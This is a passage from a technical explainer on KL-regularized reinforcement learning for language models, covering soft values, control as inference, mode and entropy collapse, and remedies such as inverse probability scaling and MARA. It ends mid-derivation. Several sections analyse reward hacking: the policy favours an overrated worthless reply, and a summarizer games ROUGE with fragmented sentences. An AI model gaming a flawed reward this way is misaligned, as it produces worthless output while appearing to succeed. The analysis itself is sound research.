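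The soft value of a prefix is also the largest achievable difference between the expected final reward and the KL penalty on the remaining tokens. This is the earlier result for $\beta\log Z$, applied to completions instead of whole replies. The soft value lies between the average and the highest reward among the reference model's completions, close to the average when $\beta$ is large and close to the highest when $\beta$ is small. It is called "soft" because the formula acts like a softened maximum when $\beta$ is small.

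Soft values also satisfy a recursion that works backward from complete replies:

$$e^{V(s)/\beta} = \sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{V(sa)/\beta}.$$

Computing these values exactly for a language model is as hard as computing $Z$, so methods that sample from the tilted optimum without training have to estimate them.

### A two-token example

We can write each of the four replies as two tokens, where the first token is $u$ for A and B and $v$ for C and D. The reference model starts with $u$ 90% of the time. After $u$, it completes A two thirds of the time and B one third. After $v$, it completes C 90% of the time and D 10%. Multiplying the two token probabilities for each reply gives its original probability.

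At $\beta=1$, the soft values of the two prefixes are

$$V(u) = \log\!\left(\tfrac23 e^0 + \tfrac13 e^1\right) \approx 0.453, \qquad V(v) = \log\!\left(0.9\,e^1 + 0.1\,e^2\right) \approx 1.159.$$

The value at the start is $\log(0.9\,e^{0.453}+0.1\,e^{1.159})\approx0.550$, which matches the $\beta\log Z$ found earlier. The first token is therefore $v$ with probability $0.1\times e^{1.159-0.550}\approx0.184$. After $v$, reply D follows with probability $0.1\times e^{2-1.159}\approx0.232$. The product of these two probabilities is 0.043, which matches D's probability in the earlier table.

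| Choice | Reference model | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ as first token | 0.100 | 0.184 | 0.672 |
| B after $u$ | 0.333 | 0.576 | 0.965 |
| D after $v$ | 0.100 | 0.232 | 0.858 |

The token $v$ has no reward of its own. It becomes more likely because the replies that continue from it have higher rewards, and at $\beta=0.25$ the main reason is the overrated reply D. An error in the reward for a finished reply can therefore change the policy from the first token onward.

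The KL penalty also divides between the tokens. At $\beta=1$, the first token contributes 0.032 to the total KL of 0.146, and the second contributes 0.114 on average.

### A Markov chain with exact values

The recursion becomes manageable if the model has a short memory and the reward is a sum of local terms. For this case, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) models text as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. A state can be the last few tokens. Each step from state $i$ to state $j$ has probability $P_{ij}$ under the reference model and earns a reward $r_{ij}$, such as a penalty for repeating a word.

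They tilt each transition to get a matrix with entries $G_{ij}=P_{ij}\,e^{r_{ij}/\beta}$. (Their $\beta$ is $1/\beta$ here.) The rows of $G$ do not generally sum to one, so $G$ does not yet give probabilities. Let $h_i$ be the exponentiated soft value of the rewards still to come from state $i$. At the end of the text no rewards remain, so $h_i=1$ for every state. Multiplying the vector $h$ by $G$ moves it back one step. The optimal probability of a step from $i$ to $j$ is

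$$\frac{G_{ij}\,h_j^{\text{after}}}{h_i^{\text{before}}},$$

where the labels refer to the times after and before that step. The tilted optimum is again a Markov chain, but its transition probabilities depend on how much text remains.

For example, suppose a model writes in either a casual or a formal style and keeps its current style with probability 0.9 at each step. Each step that ends in the formal style earns a reward of 1, and $\beta=1$. At the last step, the optimal probability of switching from casual to formal is 0.23, compared with 0.10 under the reference model. It is 0.40 with two steps left, 0.52 with three, and 0.59 with four, and it settles at 0.63 far from the end. Switching early is worth more because the formal style tends to persist and keeps earning reward.

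Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that the optimal probabilities settle in this way if every state can eventually reach every other and the chain does not move in a fixed cycle. Far from the end, $h$ approaches an eigenvector of $G$, and each additional step multiplies $h$ by the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ (about 2.46 in the example). The best achievable score grows by $\beta\log\lambda$ per step (about 0.90 in the example).

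This simple case is useful for checking the theory, but a realistic context has far too many states for the matrix, and reward models usually score the reply as a whole. Even so, the best next token can probably still depend on how much of the reply is left, even when the local rewards stay the same.

### Origins in control theory

Levine traces the link between control and inference to Kalman (1960), who showed that an algorithm for estimating a system's hidden states could also solve certain control problems. The Bellman equation, the standard recursion for values in control problems, is usually nonlinear. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) showed that an exponential transformation makes it linear for problems with KL costs, as in the recursion for $e^{V/\beta}$ above. Todorov's controller rescales the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, so text generation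 fits the setting closely if the reference model supplies the original chain.

In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009), Kappen, Gómez and Opper then rewrote Todorov's problems as minimizing a KL divergence, which reduced finding the optimal control to inference. They used approximate inference on a block-stacking task and a multi-agent game that were too large to solve exactly. Levine writes that Rawlik and Toussaint reached the same framework less directly, through work on graphical models for decision-making that includes *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010). Ziebart (2010) reached it while studying how to infer reward functions, and his version used the exponential weights without an optimality variable.

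Levine's 2018 tutorial brought these lines of work together around the optimality variable. He assumes a uniform prior over actions, and replacing that prior with a pretrained language model gives the KL-regularized objective. Korbak and colleagues credit Levine's framework for their derivation.

### Random environments and assumed luck

The next state is certain when a language model adds a token to a prefix, but when an agent calls a search engine or talks to a user, it depends partly on events outside the agent's control. Conditioning on $O=1$ then changes the probabilities of those events as well as those of the agent's actions.

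Suppose an agent can choose a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. The reference model chooses each option half the time, and $\beta=1$. The gamble is worth 0.1 on average, so the sure reward is clearly better. But the soft value of the gamble is

$$\log\left(0.01\,e^{10}+0.99\right)\approx5.40,$$

compared with 1 for the sure reward. Naive conditioning therefore gives the gamble a probability of 98.8%. It also gives a gamble a 99.6% chance of paying out, although the real chance is still 1%.

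The value of 5.40 would be correct if the agent controlled the payout, for example by writing a second token that determined it. Making a 1% event certain adds $\log100\approx4.61$ of KL, and subtracting this from the reward of 10 leaves about 5.39. With that control, the policy would earn 9.85 on average, but because the payout depends on chance, it earns 0.11. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) says that this kind of inference assumes the next state will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely.

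In longer tasks the same error enters at every step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general recursion for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, which in the notation used here is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[e^{V(s')/\beta}\right],$$

where $s'$ is the random next state. A rare but excellent outcome can dominate the average. Levine describes the resulting behavior as risk-seeking, though *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) notes that the recursion does not coincide with the one in conventional risk-seeking control.

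The remedy is to let only the policy vary. In the ELBO, we compare distributions over whole trajectories, each a sequence of actions and outcomes. If $p(o\mid a)$ is the true probability of outcome $o$ after action $a$, we allow only distributions of the form $\pi(a)\,p(o\mid a)$. The environment's probabilities then cancel from the log-ratio:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a)\,p(o\mid a)}{\pi_0(a)\,p(o\mid a)} = \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

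The penalty now applies only to the agent's actions, and the reward is averaged over outcomes using their true probabilities. For a single choice, the best policy reweights each action's prior probability by the exponential of its average reward. The gamble gets a weight of $e^{0.1}\approx1.11$ and the sure reward gets $e\approx2.72$, so the policy gambles 29% of the time.

| Policy | Probability of gambling | Average reward | Average reward minus KL penalty |
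|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Naive conditioning | 0.988 | 0.11 | −0.52 |
| Dynamics held fixed | 0.289 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Naive conditioning does worse here than leaving the reference model unchanged. The corrected policy still gambles fairly often, but only because at $\beta=1$ the added KL penalty for moving further from the reference model's even split would exceed the added expected reward.

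For longer tasks, Levine derives the corrected recursion, which with a reference policy and $\beta$ included becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')], \qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

The corrected version takes an ordinary average over events the agent can't control and a soft maximum over its own actions. The policy at each state is still a tilt of the reference policy, with $\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$. Levine notes that this version is equivalent to Ziebart's maximum causal entropy method.

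The correction weakens the equivalence with Bayesian conditioning. In the gambling example, $\beta\log Z$ is 4.72, but no policy can score above 0.65 without changing the odds. The ELBO therefore can't reach the log evidence, and the optimal policy is only the best approximation to the posterior among distributions that keep the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. For a single reply with a fixed reward, the optimal policy is exactly the posterior.

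Ordinary reinforcement learning on $J$ avoids the luck problem if the KL penalty covers only the model's own tokens, because the outcomes it trains on come from the real environment. Methods that reweight or filter whole trajectories are more prone to the problem. If a developer kept only the runs that earned 10 and trained a model to imitate them, the model would learn to gamble every time. Levine makes a related criticism of methods that fit a policy to reward-weighted samples, saying they lose the ability to handle risk properly.

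The issue affects recent work on language-model agents, including *Agentic Monte Carlo*. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) define their target as the tilted distribution over an agent's whole trajectories, treating the environment's transitions as part of the policy. They allow tools to respond randomly, in which case the target tilts the tools' responses too. Their trained value function removes some of the optimism because, for simplicity, they fit it to ordinary future rewards instead of exponentiated ones. Their algorithm still copies promising trajectories and discards poor ones, so it can favor trajectories that were merely lucky.

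That isn't always a mistake. Developers who can run the environment many times and keep the best result can select for luck, since 100 attempts at the gamble have a 63% chance of at least one payout. An agent that gets one attempt at an irreversible action can't do this, so the calculation with fixed dynamics is the right one for it.

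## What happens when the KL penalty is removed

Without the KL penalty, the objective is just the average reward, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]$. An average can't exceed its largest value, and it equals that value only if all smaller values have zero weight. The best policy therefore puts all its probability on the highest-reward reply. In the four-reply example, it always gives D, the worthless reply with a reward of 2, and leaving even 1% of the probability on A would lower the average reward by 0.02. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse.

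The penalty prevents collapse because it falls steeply as a reply's probability rises from zero. Moving a little probability from D to C lowers the average reward by 1 per unit moved, however little probability C has. The penalty's slope for C is $\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(C)}{\pi_0(C)}+1\right)$, which goes to minus infinity as $\pi(C)$ approaches zero. Giving a dropped reply a small enough probability therefore always lowers the penalty by more than it lowers the average reward. Without the penalty, nothing offsets the lost reward.

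### Ties, perfect rewards and perfect exploration

Suppose the developers notice the error in the reward model and lower D's reward to 0. B and C now tie for the highest reward, 1. Any split of the probability between them has the same expected reward, so the split depends on the training algorithm. Such ties are usual when a checker marks answers right or wrong, but rare with a learned reward model. If B scores 1.01 and C scores 1.00, the best policy never gives C.

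Correcting D removed the reward hacking but not the collapse. Korbak and colleagues point out more generally that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would have a collapsed optimum. Better exploration doesn't prevent the collapse either. If training sampled replies uniformly from all possible text, it would find the best reply sooner, but the best policy would still give only that reply. Exploration and reward quality affect which reply the policy collapses to and how quickly.

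Collapse is not always bad. Fine-tuning should reduce a model's share of harmful replies, and a user who asks for one translation may only need the best one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge the second case but give two reasons why the distribution can still matter. The spread of answers shows how uncertain the model is, and methods that use the whole distribution, such as sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer, often work better than taking the single most likely output.

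### How training picks a winner

The optimum leaves ties open, so we need to look at the updates. Assume for simplicity that the policy stores one adjustable score $z_i$, called a logit, for each reply, and that $p_i$, the probability of reply $i$, is proportional to $e^{z_i}$. Following the gradient of average reward changes each logit at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. The difference $r_i-\bar r$ is the reply's advantage. The factor $p_i$ is there because training updates on the replies it samples, and it samples common replies more often.

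Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace collapse to this factor. B and C have the same advantage, but B starts out more common, so its logit rises faster. That makes B more common still. With D's reward corrected to 0, the equation gives the following path:

| Share of good replies (B or C) | B | C | Ratio of B to C | C at the tilted optimum with the same share |
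|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (reference model) | 0.300 | 0.090 | 3.3 | 0.090 |
| 90% | 0.817 | 0.083 | 9.9 | 0.208 |
| 99% | 0.962 | 0.028 | 35 | 0.228 |
| 99.9% | 0.992 | 0.007 | 141 | 0.231 |

C is as good as B, and tilting would more than double its probability. Plain gradient training nearly eliminates it.

The ratio between B and C grows at a rate proportional to the remaining share of bad replies, because a good reply's advantage equals that share. Growth slows as training succeeds but never stops. If all replies had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the exact gradient would change nothing. Sinha and colleagues write that equal rewards also lead to collapse, but in this model collapse requires either some lower-reward replies or sampling noise.

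Sampling noise can lead one good reply to dominate another even when the two start out equally likely. Suppose replies B and C earn a reward of 1 and A earns 0, and GRPO samples eight replies, getting B five times, C once and A twice. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each good reply gets an advantage of $0.25/0.43\approx0.58$. The update applies this advantage to B five times and to C only once, so the next batch will probably contain more B, which reinforces the initial imbalance.

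A constant reward can have a similar effect if the algorithm doesn't subtract the average reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) took 10,000 next-token distributions from a translation model and applied one update to each with a reward of 1 for every token. The expected change in every logit was zero, but each update raised the probability of the sampled token, which was usually already likely. Average entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, fell from 2.9 to 2.85.

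Sinha and colleagues also claim that collapse follows from the objective whatever the optimization algorithm. That is too strong. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, compare the plain gradient with the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step so that the change in a logit is proportional to the advantage alone. The factor $p_i$ disappears, and the log-ratio of two replies changes at the rate $r_i-r_j$. Tied replies then keep their original ratio. Starting from the reference model, the policy after training time $t$ is

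$$\pi_t(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}}{Z_t},$$

which is the tilted optimum with $\beta=1/t$. Training without a penalty would pass through every tilted optimum on its way to the highest-reward replies. Cui and colleagues note that developers rarely use the natural gradient on language models because it is expensive to compute. A real network also shares its parameters between replies, so an update that favors B changes the probabilities of similar replies as well, and neither formula describes it exactly.

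Another proposal, from Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn's *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, is to subtract the predicted reward of the chosen word from its actual reward, instead of subtracting the average reward. In their example, a model has written "We had a" and gets a reward of 1 for "wedding" and 0.5 for "party". Ordinary training raises the logit of "wedding" without limit. With their change, the updates stop once the predictions are accurate, and a policy that starts from even odds settles at about 62% "wedding", which is the tilted optimum for $\beta=1$. In a small transformer playing the prisoner's dilemma, the method avoided collapse, but the results varied between trials and the policy may have been drifting toward random play. Turner and Einhorn blame collapse on fluctuating estimates of the average reward, while commenters on the essay blame poor exploration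 and a fixed learning rate. Fluctuations can't be the whole explanation, because the exact gradient has none and still raises the best reply's logit without limit.

### Dividing the reward by its frequency

The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose is inverse probability scaling. They divide each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome, and treat the probability as a constant when computing the gradient. The logits then change at the rate

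$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k,$$

which is zero when each probability is proportional to its reward. Two outcomes with equal rewards are pulled toward equal probabilities, so an early lead shrinks instead of growing.

In practice, an outcome's probability is estimated from its frequency within the GRPO group. In the batch with five B, one C and two A, each B gets a reward of $1/(5/8)=1.6$ and the single C gets $1/(1/8)=8$. The average reward is 2, so B is now below average and loses probability, while C gains it. A lower bound on the estimated frequency keeps very rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards.

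This target differs from the Bayesian posterior because it does not depend on the reference model's probabilities. With the original rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2, it always gives B and C a probability of 1/4 each and D a probability of 1/2. It also requires nonnegative rewards and changes if we add a constant to all of them. Adding a KL penalty produces a compromise between this target and the reference model's distribution.

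The method also needs a rule for when two replies count as the same outcome. Eight long replies will almost always differ in wording. If each one counted as its own outcome, each would have an estimated frequency of one eighth, all the rewards would be multiplied by eight, and GRPO's normalization would cancel the change. Replies that give a final answer or a molecule can be grouped by it, but essays have no natural grouping.

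Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which several answers fit the evidence and a program can list them all. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 50 or fewer training problems per task, and measured the share of valid answers that turned up in repeated sampling:

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs with four nodes | 16.0% | 43.9% |
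| Block structures that match a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions in two variables | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but they were measured on small problems. The causal-graph result is also sensitive to group size and frequency bound. Across 15 combinations of these settings, recovery ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%. The table shows the best combination, and the worst barely beat plain GRPO. All the HypoSpace runs kept a KL penalty, so they show that the scaling helps but don't test what happens without the penalty.

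A small grid experiment shows the mechanism more directly. Two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. With GRPO, runs reached both early in training, but nearly all later went to the one with 35 paths, despite an entropy bonus. With the scaled version, runs kept reaching both. For a language model, the equivalent would be two correct answers, one with many more derivations than the other.

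The scaling also helped in drug discovery, where a chemical language model had to propose distinct molecules scoring above 0.80. On one task, the model trained with scaling proposed 7,371, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, an established method. On a harder task, the counts were 1,478 and 1. The comparison did not include unscaled GRPO, so part of the improvement could come from changing the algorithm.

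### Early evidence from text generation

Korbak and colleagues cite studies of seven kinds of text generation as evidence that reward maximization reduces fluency and diversity. Three of the best-known studies, on summarization, translation and dialogue, show rather different problems.

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a summarizer on news articles and then fine-tuned it to maximize ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a human-written summary. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

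| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model had the best ROUGE overlap score and the worst readability. Its summaries often ended in fragments, such as single words between full stops. The model clearly lost fluency, but the cause looks more like reward hacking than distribution collapse, since ROUGE doesn't measure whether sentences are complete. Paulus and colleagues did not measure how varied the summaries were. Their combined version kept the supervised loss on human-written summaries, which held the model close to ordinary text much as a KL penalty would.

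The translation study comes closer to showing collapse. Choshen and colleagues fine-tuned a German–English system to maximize BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The average entropy of the next-token distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82, while BLEU rose slightly from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a constant reward, which carries no information about translation quality, BLEU still rose to 30.72. So almost all of the gain seems to have come from sharpening the distribution.

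Their simulations also show that the policy can collapse onto the wrong token. They gave one token a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were initially most likely a reward of 1, and all others 0. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 within 100,000 steps, so the policy became almost deterministic. Yet the best token became the most likely only if it had started second. If it started third or fourth, a token with half its reward usually stayed ahead. The theoretical optimum puts all probability on the best token, but the policy stopped exploring before it reached that optimum.

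The dialogue models that Jaques and colleagues trained without a KL penalty asked a question in every turn. The researchers mention that dialogue models are known to collapse into a few repeated replies, but their own models learned from a fixed set of recorded conversations and couldn't try out new replies. In that setting, an algorithm can overestimate the value of words it has little data on and never correct the error, so it's hard to tell how much of the degeneration came from maximizing reward rather than from this error.

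### Entropy in reasoning models

More recent measurements come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where reward errors matter less. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code with the KL coefficient set to zero. They tracked the average entropy of the next-token distribution, which is near zero when the model is almost certain of each next token.

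Entropy fell steeply at the start of every run and kept falling toward zero. Over 2,400 gradient steps, on average 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200. After 800 steps, both figures were above 93%. The relation between accuracy $R$ on held-out problems and entropy $H$ fitted the curve

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. The curve implies a ceiling of $b-a$ when the entropy runs out. It also implies diminishing returns, since lowering $H$ from 1 to 0.5 adds about $1.07a$ to accuracy, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0 adds only $0.65a$. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three different training algorithms gave the same curve.

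The fit is useful for prediction but doesn't prove that accuracy requires losing entropy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could link them whatever the cause. Cui and colleagues warn that the relation may not be universal, because other researchers saw different patterns with other starting models or with off-policy training data.

They explain the decline with a covariance. Under the natural gradient, with step size $\eta$, the change in entropy from one update is approximately

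$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{x\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(x),\,A(x)\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage. For the plain gradient, $\pi(x)A(x)$ replaces $A(x)$. Entropy falls when the likely replies are also the good ones, and rises when training discovers a good reply that was rare. In the corrected four-reply example entropy would rise at first, because the most likely reply, A, is a poor one. In a GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was largest on easy problems, where the model's first choice is usually right. Falling entropy is thus partly a sign that the base model's preferences were already good.

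A few tokens accounted for much of the effect. At the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens by covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Cui and colleagues therefore penalized only the top 0.2% of tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% in the 32-billion-parameter model. The penalty kept these tokens close to the policy that had generated the batch and did not use the reference model. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for the smaller model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the larger one, and entropy stayed more than ten times as high as in ordinary GRPO.

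Higher entropy alone didn't produce these gains. An ordinary entropy bonus had little effect at low settings and made entropy explode at a high one. At the one setting that kept entropy stable, it didn't beat the other baselines. A KL penalty toward the reference model also stabilized entropy and prevented collapse, but it lowered accuracy, which helps explain why some developers leave it out of this kind of training.

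Two other studies suggest that exploratory reasoning and calibration decline along with entropy. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy is higher at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and where models check their own work or try unusual solutions. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that stronger entropy collapse went with worse calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matched its accuracy less closely. This supports the earlier point that a collapsed policy conveys less about its own uncertainty.

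### Correct answers with less variety

A perfect checker doesn't prevent any of this. If a model can produce twenty proofs of a theorem, training can eliminate nineteen of them without losing any reward, and the frequency effect makes it tend to do so. In the HypoSpace task, the checker accepts every valid answer, but the model trained with GRPO still kept producing a small subset of them.

The loss of diversity matters most when users let the model attempt a problem several times. If a model solves each of ten problems 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent, it has about a 99% chance of solving any given problem within five attempts. A collapsed model that always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four has the same average reward, but further attempts don't solve any more problems.

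Token entropy only roughly measures this kind of variety. A model can become certain about wording and layout, which lowers entropy a great deal, while still using several solution methods. Counting distinct valid answers, as HypoSpace does, measures the loss of variety more directly when a program can enumerate them.

### Repetition from decoding

Repetitive text can also come from the decoding method, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into a reply. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, and beam search keeps several likely partial replies and returns the highest-scoring one. Both can repeat phrases even if the model's distribution is varied. Paulus and colleagues saw repeated phrases in summarizers trained without reinforcement learning. To reduce the repetition, they changed the network and blocked beam search from using the same three-word sequence twice.

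Other decoding methods sample at random. Nucleus sampling, which Sinha and colleagues credit to Holtzman and colleagues (2020), draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. Changing the sampling temperature makes the distribution sharper or flatter. These settings affect the text without changing the policy, so a fair test for collapse uses the same settings before and after training, preferably with the unmodified probabilities. A higher temperature can make a collapsed policy's output more varied, but it raises the probability of both the good and the bad replies that training had suppressed.

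## Why variety can shrink even with the KL penalty

With the KL penalty, the tilted optimum gives some probability to every reply that the reference model can produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a formal guarantee against mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on a few kinds of output. The guarantee is correct but weak, because a probability can be positive and still too small to matter. In the four-reply example at $\beta=0.1$, reply A has a probability of about one in eight million, so users would almost never see it.

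### Comparing two replies

Taking logarithms of the earlier formula for the ratio of two replies gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi^*(y)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(x)}{\pi_0(y)} + \frac{r(x)-r(y)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference model assigns the two replies equal probability, only the reward term affects their odds. A reward advantage of 0.1 then makes one reply 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta=0.1$ and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta=0.01$. The factor is about $2.7\times10^{43}$ at $\beta=0.001$, a value that *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes as commonly used. An error of size $\beta$ in a reward difference changes the odds by a factor of $e$, so the rewards need to be accurate to within roughly $\beta$, and few learned reward models can be trusted to within 0.001.

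If two replies have equal rewards, their probabilities keep the same ratio as in the prior at every $\beta$, so a rare right answer stays less likely than a common one.

When rewards and priors both differ, the two replies are equally likely at

$$\beta = \frac{r(y)-r(x)}{\log\pi_0(x)-\log\pi_0(y)}.$$

This is how D overtook B at $\beta\approx0.29$. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula on a toy policy with 100 possible outputs. Two groups of outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and prior log-probabilities of about $-4.05$ and $-5.95$, so the preference should switch at $0.25/1.90\approx0.132$. In training, it switched between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$. A developer could use the formula to choose a $\beta$ that balances two replies, but a single $\beta$ usually won't balance three or more good replies.

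### Narrowing as the correct answer

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that a narrow policy is often the correct solution to the KL-regularized objective, so better optimization or more compute won't restore variety. They call a solution "multimodal" if all high-reward replies have a high probability. When $\beta$ is small and rewards differ, the optimum isn't multimodal because the top-scoring reply gets nearly all the probability. When rewards are equal, it still isn't multimodal if the reference model gives one right answer a much higher probability than another.

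The argument is stronger when rewards vary. When all right answers earn the same reward, the optimum is as varied among them as the reference model was. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the 2026 conference version, claims in its abstract that the objective causes diversity collapse whatever the optimization algorithm, and lists equal verifiable rewards among the causes. That seems too strong when the reference model is already fairly balanced.

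Their simplest language-model experiment shows the difference. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several seeds and values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favored. The tilted optimum would keep the original ratio of 1s to 2s. That explains why 2 didn't catch up, but it doesn't explain why 2 disappeared, unless the original model hardly ever chose it, or why any run settled on 2. Gradient training tends to reinforce whatever the model samples most often, even without a penalty, and this probably accounts for part of the collapse.

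Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, got a different result in a similar toy problem. Their policy chose among 100 actions. Two separate groups of actions earned the same reward, and the starting policy slightly favored one group. GRPO covered both groups at every positive $\beta$ they tried, so a KL penalty with equal rewards doesn't always lead to collapse.

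### How MARA changes the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to make all good replies equally likely by changing their rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works as follows on each batch of sampled replies:

1. Choose a threshold $\tau$, and count every reply with a reward of at least $\tau$ as good.
2. Among the good replies, pick the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This is the anchor, $z$.
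3. Replace the reward of each good reply $y$ with $r(z)+\beta\left(\log\pi_0(z)-\log\pi_0(y)\right)$.
4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

The added term gives a good reply exactly enough extra reward to make up for its lower prior probability. Substituting the new reward into the tilted optimum gives every good reply the same weight,

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}=\pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta},$$

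where $\bar r$ is the changed reward. With the usual reverse KL penalty, there is an equivalent way to do this. The developer gives each good reply the anchor's reward and uses the anchor's prior probability when computing its penalty, which relaxes the penalty for good replies that the reference model rarely produces.

In the four-reply example with $\beta=0.5$ and $\tau=1$, the anchor is B. The reward for C rises from 1 to 1.60, and the reward for the overrated reply D rises from 2 to 2.70.

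| Rewards at $\beta=0.5$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.149 | 0.550 | 0.165 | 0.136 |
| Original with MARA | 0.083 | 0.306 | 0.306 | 0.306 |
| D corrected to 0 | 0.172 | 0.635 | 0.190 | 0.003 |
| D corrected to 0, with MARA | 0.119 | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.002 |

With correct rewards, MARA works as intended. With the faulty reward, it more than doubles the probability of the worthless reply, because it treats a rare reply scored highly by mistake the same as a rare good one. At smaller $\beta$ the effect reverses. At $\beta=0.1$, ordinary tilting gives D a probability of 99.8%, while MARA gives it only a third, because MARA ignores how far a reply's score exceeds the threshold.

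MARA's target gives every acceptable reply the same probability, and different wordings of the same idea count as separate replies. An idea with a thousand acceptable wordings would therefore get a thousand times the probability of an idea with only one. An exactly uniform target would probably also favor long replies, because they can vary in more ways than short ones. Stopping training early may avoid the worst of these effects.

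In the task of choosing 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned to give both answers almost equally often while still using the right format. The chat results are less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 real user conversations with a learned reward model, then sampled ten replies to each of a separate set of prompts. A second reward model scored the replies, and another measure estimated how many were meaningfully different:

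| Model | Score from second reward model | Distinct replies out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO (a similar algorithm) | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the scores and 0.25 for the counts. Ordinary training barely reduced the number of distinct replies, so there was little collapse to repair. Only the forward version of MARA has a noticeably higher count. A measure of variety based on the meaning of the replies fell slightly in every trained model, including both MARA versions.

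The gains in drug discovery were also modest. With 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found 6,834 distinct molecules scoring above 0.80 on one task, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT. On a task with stricter rules for synthesis, MARA found 5,635 and REINVENT 5,433. With a different reward weight, REINVENT found more on the stricter task, 5,544 to MARA's 5,353. Broader measures of chemical variety hardly changed.

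### The optimum with a forward KL penalty

Reversing the KL penalty would not necessarily preserve variety, though it is commonly expected to because reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". These labels describe what happens when a simple distribution is fitted to a complicated one. If a single bell curve has to approximate a target with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL puts it on one peak, and minimizing forward KL stretches it over both. A policy flexible enough to match the target exactly will match it under either divergence. The labels also concern distance from the target, whereas the KL penalty measures distance from the reference model.

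To see what a forward penalty does, we can solve for the optimum directly. The objective is

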